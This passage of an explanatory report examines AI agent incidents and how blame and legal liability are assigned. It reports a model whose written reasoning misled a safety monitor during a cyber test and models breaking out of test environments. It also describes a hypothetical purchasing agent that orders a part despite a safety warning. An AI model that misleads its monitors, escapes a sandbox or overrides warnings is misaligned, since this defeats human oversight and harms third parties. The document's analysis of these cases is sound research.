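This arithmetic assumes that the model doesn't affect the setup, but a model's bad reasoning can weaken the monitoring that is supposed to catch it. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because it was misled by Mythos 5's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the system flagged about half.

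A capable model may also break through the network isolation itself. Nine days before Anthropic's first disclosure, OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. If a model did this, the bottom left cell of the table would no longer be zero, and testers who relied only on isolation would have nothing else to stop the attack.

The setup can't explain the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on the same record, but a decision by Anthropic may explain part of it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It released the other version, which its employees found much more usable, and now regards leaving those tasks out as a mistake. An STPA analyst could add this decision to the control structure beside the network settings. Retraining the model would still be a different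 repair from closing a connection, and a tester who had only bought access to the model could not retrain it.

### Testing practice at other companies

Meta and Google also disclosed in August and September that their models had entered outside systems during tests. Meta's case came from an outside company's misconfigured test, and Google's involved three systems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite both as evidence that attacks on real targets aren't limited to one developer's models. The incidents are at least as good evidence about testing practice, because several organisations had given models offensive tasks without making sure the models could reach only the intended targets. The incidents alone can't show whether Google's model was more or less reckless than Anthropic's, because the tests differed.

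Testers have since changed how they work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and is searching its old records for similar cases. Anthropic's monitors now halt a run when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and the company sets requirements for partners who test unreleased models without safeguards.

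UK AISI holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, while Anthropic wants Claude to behave well even when the other protections fail. Testers need both a secure environment and a well-behaved model, because they can't know in advance which will fail. They can also make tests less likely to push a model outside the environment by listing the permitted systems, repeating the list during long runs, and checking beforehand that the command for giving up works.

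## How people assign blame: experiments and the Autopilot verdict

After an accident, jurors and newspaper readers have to decide who was at fault from one account, which may describe the machine as acting on its own or as a tool someone was using. They can't replay the accident with another machine to see what changes, as researchers can when a model attacks a real company during a test. Several recent experiments measure how much the account affects the decision.

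### Who people blame for a hacked bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado report five studies with nearly 700 British and American adults. In most versions, participants read that a widely used AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank after a conversation with a user, Henry Brown. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. Each party had its own scale, so participants could assign full blame to every party.

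The versions differed in how much the AI decided for itself. In one, Brown orders it to make money by breaking into accounts. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses to break into accounts. In a third, he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI sets out to gain money and influence. A later study added the system's developer to the story, which had either ignored its own test results or failed to test the system properly.

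| What participants read | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hack | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| The AI chooses the hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| The AI chooses the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| The user orders the hack; the developer ignored its tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The AI chooses the hack; the developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

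Participants blamed the user or the AI more, depending on which had chosen the crime. The average gap in blame was 0.96 standard deviations in the first row and 0.48 in the second, where the standard deviation measures how much the gap varied between participants. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 83 per cent of people blamed the user more in the first case, and about 68 per cent blamed the AI more in the second. Ratings of cause followed the same pattern. Letting the AI choose its goal as well as its method made no measurable difference, although it made the AI much more self-directed.

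The developer got about the same blame in both versions, and the most of anyone when the AI had chosen the hack. This experiment therefore did not bear out Timaite and Castelle's worry that people who see an agent as the actor will hold the company behind it less responsible. Adding the developer reduced the user's blame from 50 to 36, even though the new version mentioned that Brown had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's blame rating did not fall significantly.

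This is only partly reassuring, because both stories described the developer's mistakes. A company is unlikely to volunteer this information in its first statement after an accident. The experiments can't show how people would judge a developer if nobody had mentioned its mistakes.

Participants also judged people more harshly than machines for the same act. In a study that swapped the roles, Brown hacked the bank on an AI's orders, and participants rated his blame at 87. They rated the AI's blame at 47 when it obeyed the same order from him. When the hacker had also chosen the crime, the ratings were 94 for Brown and 74 for the AI.

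The last study divided the AI into a language model that planned the steps and a tool that carried them out. When the AI chose the hack, dividing it this way reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, and the tool got more blame than the model. A fuller description of a system can therefore draw attention away from the people in it if the extra detail is all about the machine.

### Testing the behaviour or the word

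Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's behaviour but did not test the word "autonomous" by itself. In their second study, "autonomously" appears only in the two versions where the AI also behaves differently. The version in which Brown orders the hack is also the only one that calls him malicious. Any of these differences could have affected the ratings.

Both versions of the story in their last study use the word "autonomously" to describe how the tool retrieved people's login details. When Brown had ordered the hack, readers still gave the tool only 50 for blame, close to the 47 given to the AI in the earlier version without the word. "Autonomously" seems to add little blame when the story makes clear who gave the order. The evidence is weak, because the two scores come from different groups who read somewhat different stories.

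A proper test would give two groups the same story, with the word "autonomous" added for only one group. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. *Who is responsible?* (2025) summarises the closest result, which comes from an older experiment. People blamed a robot about as much as environmental factors when it was portrayed as non-autonomous, and almost as much as its human partner when it was portrayed as autonomous. The two portrayals may have differed by more than that one word, though. The same review cites another study in which people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency.

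### What drivers infer from "Autopilot"

The evidence is better on the names of driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five of these names. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), each driver was given two of the names at random, without the car brands or any description of the systems. Forty-eight per cent of those asked about Autopilot, Tesla's system, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other four names, the figure was 33 per cent or less. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

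The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. About 800 people would have judged each name, so a difference of 15 percentage points is roughly six times its standard error. But many of them had probably heard of Autopilot already, and the survey can't separate the word's meaning from Tesla's reputation or its chief executive's promises. It also recorded opinions, which may differ from what people do in a car. Tesla told Digital Trends that its own research gave a completely different picture.

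Cadillac's Super Cruise watches the driver's eyes and, unlike the other four systems, doesn't warn drivers who take their hands off the wheel. Hands-off driving was therefore closer to the intended use of Super Cruise than of the others, yet fewer respondents thought it was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot. Names can leave drivers too cautious about one system and too relaxed about another.

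Later studies haven't isolated the name either. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, varied a system's marketing and training materials. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey of people who already used such systems. The survey found differences between brands, which may be due to design, marketing or who buys each car.

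*What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, of 2,186 people in the United Kingdom. It found that 42 per cent underestimated the attention a driver must pay with Autopilot on, compared with 26 per cent for Ford's BlueCruise. But 47 per cent said they didn't know about BlueCruise, twice as many as for Autopilot. Among people who gave a definite answer, 55 per cent were wrong about Autopilot and 49 per cent about BlueCruise. Much of the difference may therefore come from familiarity, since people who have never heard of a system are less likely to have a false belief about it. Every participant saw every name, so one answer could also have influenced the next.

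Moss and colleagues also asked about "an autonomous car" and "a self-driving car". For each, 31 per cent of people wrongly thought the car would need the driver's full attention. The main difference was that 20 per cent didn't know what to say about the autonomous car, compared with 12 per cent for the self-driving one. The word "autonomous" seems to confuse people more than it misleads them. It also didn't lead many to excuse the person in the driver's seat. Only 8 per cent thought that person would have no legal responsibility for an autonomous car, while 42 per cent thought they would have full responsibility.

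### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

A court can't make an AI system pay, because the law doesn't treat it as a person, so jurors who blame the AI must put that blame somewhere else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four cases. The participants divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one case.

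The participants' comments show both views of autonomy. In a case where an AI had deleted business data, one participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault because it acted "without checking with anyone first". This participant did not blame the company separately. Another reasoned that the AI could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. Three participants who had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript made three different choices:

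| Percentage of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| One kept the others in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| One shifted blame to the victim and user | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

In the third row, the participant in effect divided each original share by 0.85, the total left without the AI. The last row is harder to defend because the deployer's share fell after its own machine was removed. If the victim lost $100,000 and a court deducted the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first choice and $75,000 under the last.

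In 73 per cent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, respondents moved some of its share to the user or the victim. That includes respondents who reasonably kept the other parties' shares in the same proportions. In 27 per cent of cases, the user or victim got more blame than proportional rescaling would explain, which is a better estimate of misplaced blame. Some of that may reflect second thoughts, because no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list.

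### The person nearest the machine

People may also blame a human more when their teammate is a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans, for example by discriminating against applicants, with nothing to indicate which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, they gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was another person. They did so even when they were asked to imagine being that human.

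Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, because participants thought the AI had less freedom to act and so looked to the person who could have questioned or overruled it. This is consistent with Carro and Lagnado's results, despite an apparent conflict. Their participants gave the AI most of the blame when the story described it choosing a crime, and less when the story left its part unclear or had it following orders. A company that wants to deflect blame after an accident can therefore call its product autonomous, or call it an assistant that somebody should have been supervising.

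The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the second result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside; here, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator. The responsibility can be excessive even if the operator did something wrong.

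On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The NTSB put Vasquez's inattention first in its statement of probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But it also found serious faults at Uber. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Once the software recognised the emergency, it delayed its response by a second, which Uber had designed it to do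 to prevent braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory emergency braking during automated driving, cut the crew from two people to one, and done little to check whether the remaining driver was watching the road.

Vasquez was partly at fault, but her conviction addresses only one of these causes. Another driver would have had the same software and the same dull job, with nobody beside them. Researchers quoted by the British Psychological Society argue that constant vigilance is too much to expect when even trained pilots struggle to supervise automation for long periods. In their view, drivers are less to blame for getting distracted because the company should expect it. The remote assistant who wrongly answered "No" in Austin could easily become another moral crumple zone if Waymo's only response were retraining.

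### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a Miami jury considered a crash for which both the driver and the manufacturer bore substantial blame. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, where Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing. Benavides died and Angulo was injured.

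Tesla argued that the negligence of the driver, McGee, caused the crash, not the car's design, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. The company stressed that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. McGee admitted his mistake but testified that he had trusted the car to brake if something was in the way.

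The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged this trust. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said in closing arguments that Tesla's decision to use the term "Autopilot" at all showed it was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*. The plaintiffs also criticized the system's design, because Tesla had intended Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers turn it on elsewhere. Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, reports that Tesla later objected that the jury had heard Elon Musk's public claims about the system, but the judge rejected the objection.

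The jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Tesla owed only that share of the compensation, so dividing each payment by 0.33 gives the jury's estimate of the full loss.

| $ million | Full loss | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | About 59 | 19.5 |
| Angulo | About 70 | 23.1 |
| Punitive damages | – | 200 |
| Total | About 129, without punitive damages | 242.6 |

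Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, and the jury awarded them against Tesla alone. They make up more than four-fifths of what the company owes. Reports that Tesla was "a third to blame" and that it must pay $243 million are therefore both accurate, but they give very different impressions of the verdict. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. Business groups argue in a brief that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt non-standard features (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation contends that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, 2026).

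Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The states evidently mean three times Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and bring the total bill to about $170 million. Three times the full loss of $129 million would be $387 million, and the present punitive award is well below that.

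The verdict is weak evidence about the effect of the name "Autopilot". The 33 per cent covers Tesla's conduct as a whole, including the car's design and warnings. The IIHS survey makes it plausible that the name encouraged some drivers to relax, but it can't show that the name influenced McGee. A driver who knew that the system needed supervision might still have reached for the phone.

### California's action on the name

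A regulator can act against a misleading product name without connecting it to a particular crash. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding against the company and gave it time to correct its marketing or face a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. Claims Journal reported in February 2026 that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there and avoided the suspension.

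Surveys of what people understand by a name are much better evidence for this purpose than they were in Miami, because the question is whether an ordinary buyer would be misled. But a new name may not change much. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and Moss and colleagues found that 44 per cent of people underestimated the attention required with either version. The longer name did reduce mistakes about specific activities, such as watching television. Renaming the system also doesn't change the car, so a driver who bought a Tesla years ago can still use the same system on the same roads.

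### Two ways to overlook the design

People who blame the machine treat it as independent, and may never ask who gave it access to the data or decided that it needn't check with anyone. Others blame the nearest human as if that person were fully in control, and may not ask why the system relied on that person's constant attention. Either mistake about autonomy can leave the company with no reason to change its product.

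People who mistakenly blame an AI can also go on to blame the wrong person. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' participants first blamed the AI, then moved that blame to the user or the victim when they learned that the AI couldn't bear it. A company that describes its agent as an independent actor might therefore benefit twice, first because its own share of the fault looks smaller, and then because part of the agent's share moves to someone else.

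Blaming the company for everything would also be a mistake. McGee was looking for his phone at 62 mph, and if a verdict ignored this, drivers would conclude that their attention doesn't matter. In the bank experiments, participants gave high ratings to both a user who ordered a crime and a developer who had ignored the danger. An investigator can encourage such judgments by finding out what each party knew and could have done before asking anyone to divide the fault.

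We still can't tell what to repair from how blame is divided, just as we couldn't from shares of the cause in the cybersecurity tests. In Tempe, Herzberg might have lived if Vasquez had looked up, if the software had recognised a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, or if Uber had kept a second person in the car. Uber could have made the last two changes before the car left the depot.

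## Who is liable when several parties make one agent

Jurors can put some of the blame on a machine, but a court can only order a person or a company to pay. One example is a dispute between Air Canada and a customer. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that customers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Air Canada's staff later told Moffatt that this was not allowed. Moffatt claimed the $880 difference at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

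Air Canada had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. It also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In its February 2024 decision (quoted in Sookman, 2024), the tribunal took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The idea of a separate entity was the tribunal's reading of an argument that the airline had not explained, though accounts of the case often attribute it to Air Canada.

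Moffatt won on the ordinary ground of negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly gave out wrong information, and Moffatt lost money by relying on it. The total award was $812.02, according to Mondaq. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that the tribunal apparently heard no evidence about the kind of chatbot or who designed it. Moffatt didn't need that evidence, because the airline had provided the chatbot to its customers.

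The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy, with one defendant and a small sum. If an outside supplier's update had caused the wrong answer, Air Canada might have had a claim against that supplier, but the decision would not have shown how to resolve it.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

California has since barred the argument by statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not plead that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

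AB 316 doesn't make anybody liable, so a plaintiff still needs a ground for suing. One example is California's general rule, set out in an analysis for the California Legislature, that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. A company that took reasonable care can still win if no stricter rule applies.

Defendants also keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can present evidence of the comparative fault of other people or organisations, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. In a case about a bad purchase, the deployer could argue that a tool provider's error caused the loss, or that the buyer ignored clear instructions.

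The barred defense can be hard to distinguish from a permitted one. A developer can't argue, "The model decided to do it, so we aren't responsible," but it can argue, "We tested 10,000 purchases and had no reason to expect this." The second argument concerns what the company knew and did, which is what a court should examine. But a good lawyer will try to turn the first argument into the second, and that may be easier when the model is less predictable. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell (2025), who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems closer to the text.

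Under AB 316, a defendant can shift fault to another person or organisation, but not to an AI system. The statute has no rule for reassigning any blame that jurors would have given the AI. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some participants moved that blame to the victim. A California judge could help by telling jurors to assess each party's own conduct from the start.

### The European rules on defective products

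The European Union has gone further. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) can make companies liable even if they were careful. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. If a company substantially modifies an older product after that date, the modified version can count as a new product, so a major change to an agent sold in 2025 might bring it under the new directive.

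Member states have until the same date to put the directive into national law. If a state is late, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must read existing national law in line with it as far as they can. States also have some choices, such as whether to keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

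The directive now expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider how it may learn after its release and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. An agent maker therefore can't assume that a court will look at its software in isolation.

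Components can also be intangible. One kind is a "related service", a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The directive's preamble gives the example of traffic data supplied to a navigation system. The supplier of a defective component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the component made the product defective and was within the manufacturer's control.

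A component is within the manufacturer's "control" if the manufacturer adds it, supplies it or consents to somebody else doing so. Making a connection technically possible does not count as consent, and neither does recommending a brand. This matters for agents because many can connect to thousands of outside tools. An agent maker takes on responsibility for a flight-search tool that it offers as part of its product, but probably not for one that the customer finds and connects.

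Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a product probably had no defect when they released it. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or updates still within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any one of them (joint and several liability). The company that pays can seek contributions from the others under national law. It still owes the injured person the full amount if an outsider's conduct contributed to the damage, but it may owe less if the injured person was at fault.

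The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which could be very hard when an agent's decisions are recorded only in a company's logs. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

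The second form of help applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. If the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must then presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so each country's own law still governs claims based on carelessness.

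### What the AI Act requires of suppliers

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but gives victims no general right to compensation. It defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and its preamble explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement, which means self-directedness rather than self-sufficiency. California's definition is similar. Both laws use autonomy to help determine which systems they cover, but neither treats a more autonomous system as more responsible for itself.

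Under Article 25 of the Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. Under the same article, a deployer can legally become the provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

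These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An agent that buys office supplies or spare parts would usually not be high-risk, so its maker and its tool providers can settle most of their responsibilities by contract. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on those models, but that duty doesn't extend to the people who run a search tool.

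### The wrong charger

Suppose a European company rents out e-bikes by the month in 2028. It uses a purchasing agent to order spare parts and have them sent straight to customers. The agent's maker sells the harness, another developer's model and a parts catalogue as one product. A separate company runs the catalogue, and one of its updates swaps two columns of voltages.

The next day a customer asks for a new charger. The catalogue lists a 48-volt charger as compatible with her 36-volt battery. The seller's page has a warning that the charger is only for 48-volt batteries. The model reads the warning, mentions it in the log and places the order anyway. The rental company lets the agent buy any part under 100 euros without approval, so nobody checks the order. When the customer plugs in the charger, the battery catches fire, and the fire destroys 60,000 euros' worth of her furniture and other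 belongings. The rental company loses 30,000 euros in useless chargers and cancelled rentals.

The charger worked as designed, so its maker can be left out. The customer might sue any of the other four.

| Party | What makes it liable under the directive | What makes it liable in ordinary negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue company | The catalogue was a defective product, or a component that made the agent defective | It released the update without a reasonable test |
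| Agent maker | The agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect | It should have made the agent stop at safety warnings |
| Model developer | The model was a defective component that made the agent defective | It knew, or should have known, that the model ignored warnings, and did too little about it |
| Rental company | Usually nothing, because it used the agent and did not manufacture it | It let the agent send out electrical parts without a check |

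Under the directive, the customer would probably claim against the agent maker first. The maker can't defend itself by showing that the catalogue worked when the agent went on sale, because the faulty update came through a component it had included. Nor can it reduce what it owes her by pointing to the rental company's broad permissions. It could argue that people don't think of software that only places orders as dangerous, and that the link between a purchase and a fire is too remote. A court could disagree, since anyone who sells an agent for ordering electrical parts can foresee that a mismatched part may burn.

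The catalogue company could argue that the swapped voltages were wrong information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that wrong health advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The customer would answer that the error came from faulty software, and that the agent needed the catalogue to match parts to bikes, much as a navigation system needs traffic data. Her answer seems better, but the courts have not yet settled how to distinguish a defective data service from bad information.

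If the rental company had found the catalogue and connected it without the agent maker's consent, the agent maker would have a stronger defence. The customer could still sue the catalogue company as the manufacturer of its own software. She could also argue that an agent is defective if it places an order despite a plain warning, whichever tool gave it wrong information.

The model developer will examine the agent maker's instructions. If the agent maker told the model never to interrupt an order, the developer can argue that the defect came from the product's design and not from the component it supplied. The log is useful here, and the customer can ask the court to order its disclosure. Her order confirmation and the voltage printed on her battery might be enough to make her claim plausible.

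She may have an easier route outside the directive. She rents the bike from a company that sent her the wrong charger, and she may be able to sue that company for breach of contract without proving anything about software. Her position is close to Moffatt's. If she sued in negligence, she would have to prove that each defendant was careless. That is fairly easy to show for the rental company, but for the model developer she would need to know what it had found in its tests.

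In California, AB 316 would stop the rental company, the agent maker and the model developer from arguing in their defence that the agent acted autonomously. The law may not cover the catalogue company if that company did not develop, modify or use AI. The catalogue company could still argue that somebody should have stopped the order after the warning, but its argument would be stronger if it named the person or company at fault.

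### If the catalogue company is insolvent

Suppose a court finds all four parties at fault and divides responsibility among them as shown in the table below. The shares are invented, and they reflect a judgment about fairness rather than a measurement of cause. Suppose also that the catalogue company has no money or insurance.

| Who bears the €60,000 | Share of fault | Each pays only its share | Each is liable for the whole |
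|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue company | 40% | €0 | €0 |
| Rental company | 30% | €18,000 | €30,000 |
| Model developer | 20% | €12,000 | €20,000 |
| Agent maker | 10% | €6,000 | €10,000 |
| Customer | 0% | €24,000 | €0 |

The last column assumes that the three solvent companies divide the missing 24,000 euros in proportion to their own shares. The customer doesn't have to wait for them to do so. She can collect everything from one company, which can then pursue the other two for their shares.

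Negligence law divides liability differently from place to place. In the Florida verdict against Tesla, the company owed only its own third of the compensation. California generally makes defendants jointly liable for property damage and other economic losses, but only for their own shares of pain and suffering. Many European countries make wrongdoers jointly liable for the whole loss.

Under the directive, the customer gets the result in the last column, but the companies may divide the bill differently. The rental company is not liable under the directive, so the others would have to recover its 30,000 euros under national law. If they couldn't, and split the whole loss in the same two-to-one ratio, the model developer would pay 40,000 euros and the agent maker 20,000. The agent maker would then bear a third of the loss with a tenth of the fault.

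The agent maker may be unable to recover from the catalogue company even if the catalogue company is solvent. Under the directive, a manufacturer can waive by contract its claim against the maker of a software component if that maker is a small or very small business. This makes it easier for small firms to sell tools without risking ruin. The waiver doesn't affect the customer's own claim.

If the rental company is insolvent, the directive helps her only if the agent or one of its components was defective. If the agent had worked well and the rental company had switched off a safety check, she might have a good claim against the rental company, which has no money, and none against anyone else. Member states may set up compensation schemes for cases where every liable company is insolvent, but the directive doesn't require them to.

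### Losses outside the directive

The rental company can't use the directive to recover its own 30,000 euros, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. A purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination can't support a claim by itself.

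Many of the failures people worry about with software agents would therefore fall outside the directive. Lemkin's deleted database held business records. The altered email tool exposed private correspondence. Moffatt lost only money, as would a traveller whose booking agent bought the wrong ticket. The directive is much better suited to a robotaxi that injures somebody.

Negligence law may not fill this gap. Courts in the United States and several other countries are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship. The rental company will mostly depend on its contract with the agent maker, and that contract may limit compensation to a few months' fees. A deployer should check that limit before deciding how much the agent may spend.

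### Tracing fault through the agent's conduct

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that existing law fits AI agents poorly because it is designed for simple tools that people control and for people who answer for themselves, and an agent is neither. They describe a "CreatorBot" whose user asks for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The agents' autonomy then protects everyone involved from liability. No one can sue the agents, the user made a general, lawful request and didn't supervise the copying, and the developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses.

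One proposal is to use an AI system's behavior as evidence about the people behind it, without treating the system as a person. The system's goal-directedness stands in for intent, its predictive processing for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. An investigator then draws a graph of the developers, deployers, users and AI systems, with links showing how they influenced one another, and uses it to apportion responsibility.

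In the charger case, the log might show that the agent put fast delivery above everything else, which would lead the investigator to whoever set that goal. The model's note about the warning would show that the system had the relevant information, so the investigator would ask who should have made the system act on it. The investigator would also look at the agent maker and the rental company, because there was no rule for electrical parts. This is similar to the STPA analysis of the school bus incident, with a court deciding compensation at the end.

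AB 316 still lets a Californian defendant argue that an agent's conduct was unforeseeable. The method could help to test that argument by providing a record of what the agent had detected before it acted. But evidence that the model detected a danger doesn't prove that its developer foresaw it, since the developer might never have seen the catalogue or the rental company's permissions. To show that the developer foresaw the danger, a claimant would need test results, earlier complaints or reports of similar failures.

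Using a model's written reasoning as evidence also creates a bad incentive. If notes such as "this charger may not fit" help customers win lawsuits, a company might save money by training its model to write fewer of them. That would make the agent harder to monitor and leave customers with less evidence. A court could reduce the incentive by treating an unexplained lack of records as evidence against the company, much as the directive treats a refusal to disclose.

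The responsibility gap may also be narrower than the CreatorBot example suggests. That example relies heavily on copyright doctrines, which may require a deliberate act of copying or an ability to supervise it, whereas negligence requires neither. The rental company can be careless in giving an agent broad permissions even if it never foresaw this particular charger, provided that harm of this general kind was foreseeable. The tribunal in Moffatt held the airline liable without analysing the chatbot. The method would be more useful for dividing liability among several companies than for finding a first company to hold liable.

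### Proposals to concentrate liability

US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a draft text on 2 December. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

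The statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) mentions models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The liability rule suits those incidents well. The companies whose systems the models entered had no contract with the developer and could not protect themselves by choosing a safer product. Replays also showed that changing the model often changed the result, so a developer had an opportunity to prevent the harm.

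The charger is a harder case because it isn't clear whose intentions would count. The rental company intended the agent to buy chargers, but nobody intended it to buy this one. Liability will depend on the final definition of "unintended action". If the term covers every mistake, the developer becomes liable for almost everything that people do with its model. If it covers only conduct outside the assigned task, the customer would have to rely on another law.

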